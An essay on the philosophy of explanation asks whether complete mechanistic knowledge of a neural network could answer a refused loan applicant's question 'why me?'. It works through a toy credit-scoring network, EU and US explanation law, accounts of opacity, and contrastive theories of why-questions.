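# Levels of explanation and the question "why me?": what complete knowledge of a neural network could tell a person about a decision

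## A refused applicant, a neural network and the assumption of complete knowledge

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer programs to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Some of these programs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a computer has tuned on past cases, rather than on rules written by a person, as in older programs. Lenders often prefer simpler models that their staff find easy to work with (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*), but researchers have tried much more elaborate ones on credit data. The decision subject is the person the program decides about, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the program. A decision subject who is refused often wants to know why, and the simplest form of that question is "why me?"

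Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's outputs by identifying its internal parts and what they cause. Philosophers distinguish levels of explanation, meaning that one event can have several correct explanations in different terms. A car stops because the brake pads grip a disc, and also because the driver saw a child in the road. A bystander who asks why it stopped almost certainly wants the second explanation. The question is whether complete knowledge of a network's internal mechanism could ever give refused applicants the explanation they are asking for.

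### How a network turns an application into a decision

A neural network takes numbers as input, so the bank first describes each applicant with a short list of numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes these inputs to a layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by its own weight, a number that sets how strongly and in which direction that input counts. The unit then adds up the results and a constant, called a bias (the term has nothing to do with prejudice), and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule keeps the sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The unit's output is called its activation, and it differs from one applicant to the next even though the weights stay the same.

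Units that sit between the inputs and the final output are hidden units. A large network has many layers of them, each feeding the next. A very small one, with two hidden units in a single layer, is enough to show how the thing works. Suppose a bank records three facts about each applicant: income (x1), length of credit history (x2) and the rate at which people in the applicant's area default on loans (x3). The network then calculates:

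h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, x3 − 0.2)

score = 0.3 + 0.8 h1 − 1.5 h2

The expression "max(0, …)" is the rule just described, which turns any negative sum into zero. So h1 stays at zero until income and credit history together pass 0.5, and rises from there. Similarly, h2 stays at zero until the area's default rate passes 0.2. h1 raises the score and h2 lowers it. The bank approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

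Maya applies. Her income is 0.5, her credit history 0.3 and her area's default rate 0.4.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of h1 | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Activation of h2 | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What h1 adds to the score | 0.8 × 0.3 | +0.24 |
| What h2 takes away | 1.5 × 0.2 | −0.30 |
| Score | 0.3 + 0.24 − 0.30 | 0.24 |

Her score falls 0.26 short of the line and the bank refuses her.

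Maya's score of 0.24 is not the probability that she will repay, since scores in this model can range from −0.9 to 1.5. The network produces the score, but the bank decides what to do with it by setting a cut-off, in this case 0.5. A bank more willing to take risks could use the same network with a cut-off of 0.2 and lend to her.

In a real system, weights such as the 0.8 and the −1.5 come from training rather than being typed in by a person. A computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores a past borrower whose outcome the bank already knows, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over the whole file of past borrowers, usually many times. A weight of −1.5 on h2 would then mean, roughly, that past borrowers from high-default areas repaid less often than their income and credit history alone would suggest. Nobody at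 the bank needs to have decided that an applicant's area should count against her, although somebody did decide to include the area's default rate among the inputs.

Interpretability researchers call a unit a feature if it responds to something describable, such as a mention of bankruptcy. A feature can also be a direction in the network's internal activity (a fixed pattern across many units) that responds in this way. In Maya's model each hidden unit is a feature. For example, h2 responds only to a default rate above 0.2. In large models features rarely correspond to single units, and researchers need special methods to find them. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that together carry out one step of a computation. The path from x3 through h2 to the score is a circuit that lowers the scores of applicants who live where many people default.

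### When nothing about the mechanism is hidden

Eleven numbers define this network (eight weights, three of which are zero, and three constants). The reader already knows all of them except the zeros, which are the weights on inputs that a hidden unit ignores, and also knows both activations, both features and what every connection does. There is no further fact about how the network turned the inputs into 0.24.

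Maya can know all this too. She can check the arithmetic, agree with every line, and still ask "why me?" She might be asking why her neighbours' debts should count against her, or how much she would have had to earn to be approved. She can use the formula to answer the second question in a minute, but it is much less clear that it helps with the first at all.

Her position is a small-scale example of what can be called complete mechanistic knowledge. This assumes, for argument's sake, that somebody knows every weight, activation, feature and circuit of a network and describes them all correctly. Our knowledge of real systems falls far short of this. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, contrasts a decision tree for loans, where an analyst can trace each step from income to decision, with large language models, where the usual tools give only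 approximations that nobody can guarantee.

Complete knowledge of a neural network is a remote prospect, but assuming it helps to separate two complaints about automated decisions that usually arrive together. The first is that nobody knows what the machine did, and the second is that knowing would not help. Better science could in principle resolve the first, but if the second is sound, no amount of that kind of science will resolve it. Granting the science in advance makes it possible to judge the second complaint on its own.

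The assumption covers only the network. It does not include the bank's old loan files, its managers' reasons for choosing 0.5, or the law on what lenders may consider. An answer to Maya that uses any of these goes beyond complete mechanistic knowledge, even if every bank has them at hand.

### What the law promises a refused applicant

Legislators have already promised people like Maya an explanation, but the wording leaves fairly open what kind. The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing EUR 10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The firm told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her suggested she was a very good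 credit risk. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor, which is roughly what the table above shows. The Court of Justice instead required the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough by itself. The judges added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much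 she gets to see.

The judges did not rule that mechanism is the wrong kind of answer. They objected to the formula because an ordinary person could not follow it, but Maya's formula takes three lines. They also wrote both that CK must be able to understand "the reasons which led to that decision" and that she has a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved". They did not have to decide whether these are the same thing.

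The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that a human official bases on a system's output. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer of a high-risk system must give an adversely affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Legislators voted to postpone those rules in June 2026, citing late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities in the official text on EUR-Lex. The list includes systems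 for hiring and for access to essential services, so the right should matter to job applicants and benefit claimants. It may never matter for a loan like Maya's, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive already does so in Article 18(8), which entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of any automated processing.

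American law requires something more specific, but only for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rule and its purposes as requiring the listed reasons to match the actual basis of the model's decision. The duty has outlasted two policy changes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining its decisions. It withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remained, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The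 CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The summary of the amendment, in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, and does not mention notices.

The change on disparate impact could still make a notice less useful. Disparate-impact liability covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. Under the new rule, the Act creates no such liability, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. If an American applicant learned that she was refused because of her area's default rate, in a city where area tracks race, she would now find it harder to act on that information under the Act.

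It is also unclear what a lender should write on Maya's notice. Her area is the only thing subtracted from her total, so it is the natural reason to give. But a lender that compared her with approved applicants from the same area could just as truthfully name her income or her short credit history. Shanklin and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. They take three published tests of whether an explanation is faithful to a model and show that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

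### The argument that mechanism is the wrong kind of answer

Suppose that deployers complied with all of these duties and knew everything about their networks besides. On one view Maya would still not have her answer. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. A decision subject who asks "why me?" is asking for one kind of answer, a reason that bears on whether the refusal was right.
2. Complete mechanistic knowledge gives another kind of answer, an account of how the inputs caused the output.
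3. However detailed it becomes, the second kind of answer does not yield the first.

If all three hold, complete mechanistic knowledge cannot answer the question.

Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (what supports the result). He places explainability, which concerns a system's internal logic, in the first and justifiability in the second. As he reads it, the legal right to an explanation covers a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. In consumer credit, in his view, a system will satisfy that right only if the deployer can justify its decisions by legal and social norms. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a conference paper on the same European rules, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It claims that legal explanations presuppose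 both causal intelligibility and normative justification, and concludes that most modern machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either.

With complete mechanistic knowledge, part of each argument would no longer apply. Górski objects partly to explanations that overwhelm the applicant with technical detail, and a good writer who fully understood the network could write clearer ones. The assumption also grants causal intelligibility, at least to an expert. The normative part remains, and it depends on the three premises.

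Each premise can be challenged. The first treats "why me?" as one question, but it may be several. Someone who only wants to know what to change before applying again is asking about causes, and the Court of Justice thought that an answer of roughly that sort might be enough for CK. The second premise looks hard to challenge when the mechanism is presented as a column of figures, but less so when someone describes it in words. "Your area's default rate counted against you" is a true statement about h2, and it is also the sort of reason a loan officer might give.

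The third premise depends on what "yield" means. If it means "entail, with nothing added", the premise is true but fairly trivial, since bare facts about how a refusal came about never entail a verdict on whether it was right, no matter who or what made it. If it means "supply, together with standards that both sides already accept", the premise is much stronger and may well be false. For example, if Maya and her bank agree that people should not be penalised for their neighbours' defaults, she has most of what she needs to make her complaint once she learns that her area lowered her score by 0.30 and that the score fell 0.26 short.

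## Kinds of opacity and which of them interpretability removes

Maya's network has eleven numbers, so anyone willing to do a little arithmetic can know all of it. People who call larger networks opaque, or "black boxes", can mean several things. The bank may be keeping the model secret, the applicant may lack the training to read it, or the engineers who built it may not know what it learned. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), nearly all developers are in this last position. Complete mechanistic knowledge would remove only some of this ignorance, and how much would depend on the person.

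### Opaque to whom?

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from a definition that *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave for scientific simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts someone would need to explain its result. Opacity is therefore a relation between a system and a person. The network was opaque to Maya when the refusal arrived. Once she had worked through the formula, the arithmetic was no longer opaque to her, although the network had not changed.

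Different people may also need different elements. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to AI and argues that a network's weights are the wrong sort of element for many people.

Humphreys also defines a stronger condition, in which a process is essentially opaque to people whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many steps for anyone to check. If every weight is a relevant element, a network with hundreds of billions of weights must be essentially opaque too, and nobody could hold complete mechanistic knowledge of it in mind.

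But perhaps not every weight is relevant. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that if a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, we would have "a mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A full list of a large network's weights has the same problem. Complete mechanistic knowledge also includes correct descriptions of the features and circuits, so it assumes that somebody has already found the network's equivalent of temperature. An engineer who knows the features and circuits, and can look up any weight when necessary, may well know everything that matters.

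On a strict reading of Humphreys's definition, a process is as opaque to a person who lacks one relevant fact as to a person who knows nothing. Claus Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro also defends a graded notion in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A graded notion suits refused applicants better, since few will ever learn everything and most would settle for learning much more.

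### Secret, technical, complicated or strange

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical training, and the way machine learning works at the scale where it is useful. These sources need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, but people without technical training still won't be able to read the disclosed code. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case.

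Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on Burrell's list and point out that secrecy and lack of training have little to do with machine learning in particular. A lender might hide a paper checklist to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. Selbst and Barocas think that two other properties set machine learning apart, and that people often confuse the two.

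One kind of opacity is inscrutability, in which a model's rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Selbst and Barocas's test is whether a person can work out in their head how the model would turn various inputs into outputs. This is easier if the model has few inputs, if its output changes steadily and without jumps, and if raising a given input always moves the output in the same direction. Maya's network does fairly well on this test because it has three inputs and more income never lowers anyone's score, although extra income has no effect until h1 switches on.

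The other property is being non-intuitive, which means that people can read the rule but can't think of a sensible story about why it works. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. The default rate in Maya's area is intuitive, because most people can think of some reason why it might predict default. If the bank had instead used the share of capital letters on her application form, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but neither Maya nor the engineer would have any idea why capital letters should matter.

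### What an expert may still not know

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program that skilled people with full access may lack, leaving aside secrecy and lay ignorance. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and data.

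Someone can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to calculate, but discovered coding errors only when they compared the results of two standard software packages. When cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer, nobody will find the fault by reading the code.

An engineer can trace how every unit in a deep neural network responds to an input and still not know what rule the network has learned or how much each unit contributed, so the network lacks functional transparency. Following one case from start to finish does not provide functional transparency either. For instance, the worked table of Maya's score does not show what happens to applicants from areas with a default rate below 0.2.

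Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, grades systems by how much access they allow. A tractable system consists of operations that a computer can carry out exactly, so every program is tractable. A trained person can inspect an intelligible system piece by piece, and can take in a fathomable one all at once, working through each calculation in reasonable time. A simple linear regression is all three. A long list of rules is tractable and intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is only tractable (as is a human being, according to Zerilli's table). Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, but Maya's network is not linear, because of the "max" rule, and anyone can still work through it in a minute, so linearity is probably better treated as a rule of thumb.

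Zerilli adds that a merely tractable system has a formal explanation but no semantic one. A semantic explanation describes what the system's individual parts do to produce the output, which is more or less what interpretability researchers are looking for.

### A model nobody finds opaque

These classifications all concern what people know about the system itself or its rules. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, focuses more on how the model relates to the world. Sullivan uses "link uncertainty" to mean a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent.

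The best illustration is a model with no hidden parts. To study why neighbourhoods segregate, the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds, the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every move, but at first the model showed only that mild preferences could segregate a city. Researchers needed evidence about real cities to find out whether such preferences had segregated any of them, and the limited evidence they have came many years later.

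Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. In tests on 78 medical problems, it made more accurate predictions than rival models. This shows that schizophrenia, for example, can be predicted from past records, but it does not explain why a given marker goes with a given disease. Sullivan argues that a closer look at the weights would not explain this either. In later work, Sullivan calls opacity largely an external problem, one of connecting the model to its target. Sullivan accepts that hidden details can stop us from understanding how the model itself works, but claims that this matters much less than people suppose when the question is about disease.

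### What complete knowledge would remove

Suppose Maya's bank replaces its small model with a very large network, and one of the bank's engineers has complete mechanistic knowledge of that network. The bank has not yet told Maya anything.

| Kind of opacity | For the engineer | For Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | None to begin with | Stays until the bank, a court or a regulator discloses something |
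| Lack of technical training | None to begin with | Stays until somebody explains the system in ordinary terms |
| Form and scale (inscrutable, or tractable without being intelligible) | Goes | Goes only if the engineer can give her a short, readable account |
| Ignorance of the algorithm | Goes | Goes only if the engineer can give her a short, readable account |
| Ignorance of the code | Goes for the network, stays for the software around it | Stays, but she rarely needs it |
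| Ignorance of the particular run | Goes for the activations, stays for errors in the data | Stays, though she may spot errors in her own data |
| Non-intuitive rules | Stays | Stays |
| Uncertain link to the world | Stays | Stays |

Complete knowledge removes the opacity of form and scale for the engineer partly because we assume that someone has already described every feature correctly. Selbst and Barocas note that a network may build features that defy description because they have no equivalent in human thought. In practice, overcoming that difficulty might be most of the work.

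The row on the particular run is easy to overlook. Suppose the default rate in Maya's area was 0.04, but a clerk typed 0.4. With the right figure, h2 would have been zero, her score would have been 0.54, and the bank would have lent to her. The engineer could inspect every weight, activation and circuit without finding anything wrong. Maya might be the first to suspect the figure, because she knows her neighbourhood.

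Errors in the old data are harder to catch than typing mistakes. Creel's example is the risk scores that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. These scores often count a defendant's previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crime, the scores reproduce that difference. To detect this, somebody has to know how officials collected the data.

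The last two rows matter most for Maya's question. The engineer can tell her that the −1.5 on h2 reflects worse repayment by past borrowers from high-default areas. But the weight could be −1.5 whether they repaid less often because a large employer closed one year or because lenders charged people in those areas more. The cause matters because if it was a factory that closed ten years ago, the pattern may no longer hold.

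*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding a network's decision-making without reference to such questions, as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it or designing a better one. This is a sensible standard for engineers, and our engineer meets it in full without knowing why anybody defaulted.

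Explaining the correlation would not settle whether the bank should use it. Even if living in a high-default area makes people more likely to default, Maya can object that it is unfair to hold this against her. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them. This works fairly well for her area's default rate, because she and the bank can argue about whether neighbours' debts should count. Neither would know how to argue about whether capital letters should count. Shared standards therefore help an applicant only if both sides can see how those standards apply to the rule.

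Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. None of that is in the weights. They also insist that an understandable model is a necessary starting point. I think that describes the engineer's contribution correctly, because nobody can investigate or object to the area default rates until someone knows that the network uses them.

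### Understanding without the full detail

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) treats opacity as a lack of understanding rather than a lack of facts. On this account, a model is transparent to someone who can understand it well enough. To understand why something happened, a person need only accept an explanation that describes the relevant causal patterns and be able to use that information. Burrell's three sources of opacity are then alike, since each leaves someone unable to understand the system. A good simplified explanation might reduce the opacity from all three, even if no one traces a circuit.

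Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the original model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real case. If all the copies were close enough to Maya's application, the formula for her original network would be:

score = 0.2 + 0.8 × income + 0.8 × credit history − 1.5 × area default rate

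This gives her the correct score of 0.24. It leaves out the hidden units and their thresholds, and she can use it to work out what difference a higher income would make. The bank could also give it to her without disclosing the network, which addresses at least some of the concern about trade secrets.

However, the formula is wrong about other people. For an applicant with an income of 0.3, a credit history of 0.3 and an area default rate of zero, the formula predicts a score of 0.68 and an approval, but the network gives 0.38 and the bank refuses. Critics conclude that such methods produce rationalisations, because the substitute model works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it.

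Fleisher replies that scientists rely on false models all the time. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, yet students who learn it still understand something real about gases. The simplification makes the law easier to use and indicates that the interactions hardly matter in ordinary conditions. LIME has had comparable successes. Researchers used it to learn that a network that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background, and they didn't need to know the network's circuits.

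I find this a convincing reply to the claim that only a complete account can explain anything. But physicists know where the gas law breaks down, and somebody needs to know the same about the formula the bank gives Maya. The formula is reliable only while her income and credit history add up to more than 0.5 and her area's default rate is above 0.2, and we know those limits because we know the network. If an applicant misses the cut-off by 0.01, an influence that the explanation rounds down to zero may have decided the case. Complete mechanistic knowledge could therefore help applicants who never see any of it, by letting an expert check the simple explanations they receive.

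Fleisher does not claim that understanding a decision in this sense justifies it. A bank that turns someone down also owes them a normative explanation, meaning the moral reasons for treating them that way. The explanation must be accurate, so if the bank cites a low income, the income must have driven the decision. The applicant must also be able to understand it. Methods like LIME can help with both requirements. Zerilli goes further and argues that a simplified explanation which tracks the system's behaviour, and is framed in terms of something like beliefs and goals, is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. But an accurate, easily understood reason can still be a bad one. Maya already understands that her area's default rate lowered her score, and she is complaining that it did.

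## What the question "why me?" asks

When Maya complains that her area lowered her score, she has picked one of several questions that "why me?" can express. She might instead want to know how to get the loan next time, why the bank lent to a colleague on the same salary, or why a computer program is handling her application at all. Philosophers of explanation have developed fairly exact ways to tell such questions apart, which we can use to work out which versions of "why me?" someone could answer by studying the network.

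### The parts of a why-question

In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an explanation answers a why-question, and that people can use the same words to ask different questions. Three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic is the fact to be explained, here that the bank refused Maya. The contrast class is a set of alternatives, of which only the topic came true. The relevance relation is the kind of factor that counts as an answer, such as an earlier event, a motive or a purpose.

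A question is a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, and a direct answer to it has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". The answer is true only if P and A are true, every other member of X is false, and A stands in the relation R to P and X. If the bank had also refused Jonas, "why me and not Jonas?" would have no answer, and the bank could only correct the assumption that it hadn't refused him.

Van Fraassen illustrates the contrast class with paresis, a brain disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. A mother asks why her eldest son has it when her other sons don't. "Because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But suppose every member of the son's country club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he, of all the members, has paresis. The syphilis still caused his illness, but it no longer answers the question, and neither does anything else doctors know.

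The relevance relation matters just as much. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is true but impudent, because the father wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company". If the two of them had been rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would have been right. Similarly, a bank that sends Maya the arithmetic behind her score may or may not be answering her question, depending on what she wanted to know.

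In a conversation, people can usually sort this out by asking again. But a bank writes a refusal letter before it has heard the applicant's question, so in practice the bank chooses the contrast and the kind of factor on the applicant's behalf.

On van Fraassen's account, an all-knowing being would have all the information it needed to answer any why-question about an event, but that information would not be an explanation by itself. Information is an explanation only in relation to a particular question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to somebody else. Van Fraassen therefore rejects the idea that such a being would have the one complete explanation, of which humans grasp only parts. An engineer who knows everything about Maya's network is in a similar position on a much smaller scale. The engineer needs to know what Maya is asking before giving an explanation, which is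 not a defect in the engineer's knowledge as long as it contains the answer.

### One mechanism, several answers

When there is a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton suggests they are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the shortage of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

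Lipton calls the alternative in such a question the foil. Under his difference condition, to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case where the foil did not happen. A cause shared by both cases cannot explain the contrast, even if it was necessary.

Suppose that two other people applied to Maya's bank in the same week.

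| Applicant | Income | Credit history | Area default rate | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.24 | Refused |
| Jonas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54 | Approved |
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.56 | Approved |

The bank refused Maya and not Jonas because the default rate is higher in her area. They have the same income and credit history, so neither can explain the difference. The default rate in Jonas's area is too low to switch on h2, so he doesn't lose the 0.30 that Maya loses.

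The answer changes to credit history when Maya is compared with Ana. Their areas have the same default rate, which lowers both scores by 0.30, so area doesn't explain the difference between them. Ana's longer credit history gives her an h1 of 0.7 instead of Maya's 0.3, which adds 0.56 to her score instead of 0.24.

Maya might also ask why the bank refused her instead of approving her, without comparing herself to anyone. This question has several answers. With her other figures unchanged, the bank would have approved her if her area's default rate had been about 0.227 or lower, if her credit history had been at least 0.625, or if her income had been at least 0.825. Some combinations of smaller changes would also have been enough.

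Van Fraassen warns that answers like these can't simply be combined. After a fatal car crash, a mechanic may blame the brakes and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Each takes the other's cause as given, and nobody can take both views at once. Similarly, blaming Maya's area takes her credit history as given, and vice versa. If the bank's letter lists both as "reasons", she can't tell whether she needs to change one of them or both.

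All these answers come from the same eleven numbers, which don't make Jonas a better comparison than Ana. A person has to choose the comparison, and a lender that would rather not discuss neighbourhoods can usually find one, like Ana, that doesn't involve them.

Real applicants tend to differ in several ways, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation should cite in that case. Omar, for example, has an income of 0.7, a credit history of 0.5 and an area default rate of 0.3, and his score is 0.71. His income and his credit history each put him 0.16 ahead of Maya, and his area puts him 0.15 ahead. She needed another 0.26, so she would have needed at least two of these three advantages. "Any two of these three" is therefore a good answer, and the engineer can read it off the network, but it would be wrong to call any one of them "the" difference between her and Omar.

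Lipton also suggests that someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones fell ill is often interested only in Smith, and wants to know what would have been different in Smith's past if Smith had stayed healthy. That question is vague because there are many ways of staying healthy, and mentioning Jones makes it more precise by holding fixed everything the two have in common. On this view, when Maya asks about Jonas, she is really asking what would have had to be different for her, given her income and credit history. That is probably true of some applicants. But unlike a disease, a loan is something people decide to give or withhold, and treating similar applicants differently can be unfair, so Maya may care about how the bank treated Jonas for its own sake.

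Another of Lipton's examples comes close to assuming complete knowledge. A car is belching black smoke, and God gives the owner a full explanation, from which it follows that the car must smoke. This may not help the owner much, because many of the causes of the smoke are also needed for the car to run normally, and removing one could stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

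A bare table of Maya's score has the same fault, because it includes things she shares with people the bank approved. Complete mechanistic knowledge goes further, because it covers what the network would do with every possible application. The engineer can run applications from Jonas, Ana and any imaginary Maya through the network and find the difference each time.

### Four readings of "why me?"

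Maya's question has at least four readings. On the outcome reading, she asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her. On the comparison reading, she asks why it refused her rather than someone like her. Both readings have the same topic but different contrast classes.

The criterion reading changes the topic of the question, because she is now asking why a certain factor counts. She wants to know why the system uses a rule that lowers an applicant's score for high default rates in an area, rather than a rule that ignores them. On the authority reading, she asks why this system gets to judge her, rather than a loan officer or a different model.

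| Reading | Maya's question | What an answer draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Why did the bank refuse me and not approve me? | The network, the cut-off and her application |
| Comparison | Why did the bank refuse me and not someone like me? | The same things, and the other person's application |
| Criterion | Why does my area's default rate count? | The old loan files, the bank's choice of inputs, and standards for fair lending |
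| Authority | Why does this system get to judge me? | The bank's decision to use it, and the law that allows this |

The same applicant can move from one reading of "why me?" to another. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a lender that refuses someone a mortgage because they have no long-term loan history. That explanation is useful to an applicant who wants to do better next time, whereas "the system considered you a risk" would be useless. But the applicant may then ask why loan history counts. It might be good evidence that someone borrows responsibly, or it might only be a sign that they are well off, in which case the rule could entrench existing inequality. Taylor thinks that people who ask this want the reason for the rule. It may make no sense to ask a machine for such a reason, but the company using the machine may have one.

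Taylor draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar for the authority reading. Lazar argues that automated decisions intensify the power institutions already have over people. He concludes that those who authorise this power must be able to find out whether the institution is using it legitimately and with proper authority. Maya could demand this of the bank even if the network had approved her.

The premise is that a refused applicant wants a reason that bears on whether the refusal was right. This holds for the authority reading and for most questions on the criterion reading, but not for the outcome reading, where complete mechanistic knowledge serves the applicant well. The comparison reading falls in between. Maya's question has a factual answer, which is that she and Jonas differ only in their areas, but she may want that fact as evidence that the bank treated her unfairly.

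Evidence of this kind can mislead. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Janet, a rejected applicant, might well suspect that her sex was the reason. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, knowing her sex doesn't help us estimate her chances, so her choice of department is the better answer. An engineer with complete knowledge of a network could make a similar check, for example by establishing that the network can respond to ethnicity only through the area default rate. But Janet could still ask why the departments that women preferred were harder to get into, and she couldn't learn that from her own application.

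### A class with only one A

Janet's last question is more about the arrangement she is in than about her. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Haslanger (2015) discusses a simple case of this from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher with fifty students announces in advance that there will be one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final paper and gets the A. Garfinkel argues that the paper's originality and thoughtfulness do not adequately explain her grade, because if ten students had written original and thoughtful papers, nine of them would still not have got an A. Mary got the A because her paper was the best in the class.

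The teacher's rule changes the contrast class. If the teacher had graded each paper separately, the fifty students could have received any of 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, combinations of the three grades. The rule allows only about 3 × 10¹⁵ of these, each with exactly one A. Garfinkel calls such a limit a structural condition. Nobody could discover the rule by studying Mary's paper.

Maya's bank lends to anyone who scores 0.5 or more, so Jonas's loan didn't reduce her chance of getting one. If the bank instead had money for only a hundred loans a month and gave them to the hundred highest scorers, a score of 0.24 might be enough in a quiet month but not in a busy one.

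Employers are usually in this position, because they have a fixed number of posts. A rejected candidate could know everything about the scoring network, including her own score, and still not know why she was rejected until she learned how many posts there were and how the other candidates scored. She could improve her application and get the job next time, but another candidate would then be rejected instead.

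Haslanger argues that structural explanations are often better because they are more stable. 49 of the students would have gone without an A whatever they had written. Structural explanations also raise new questions, such as why a person is in this structure and why the structure exists. On the authority reading, Maya is asking a very similar question.

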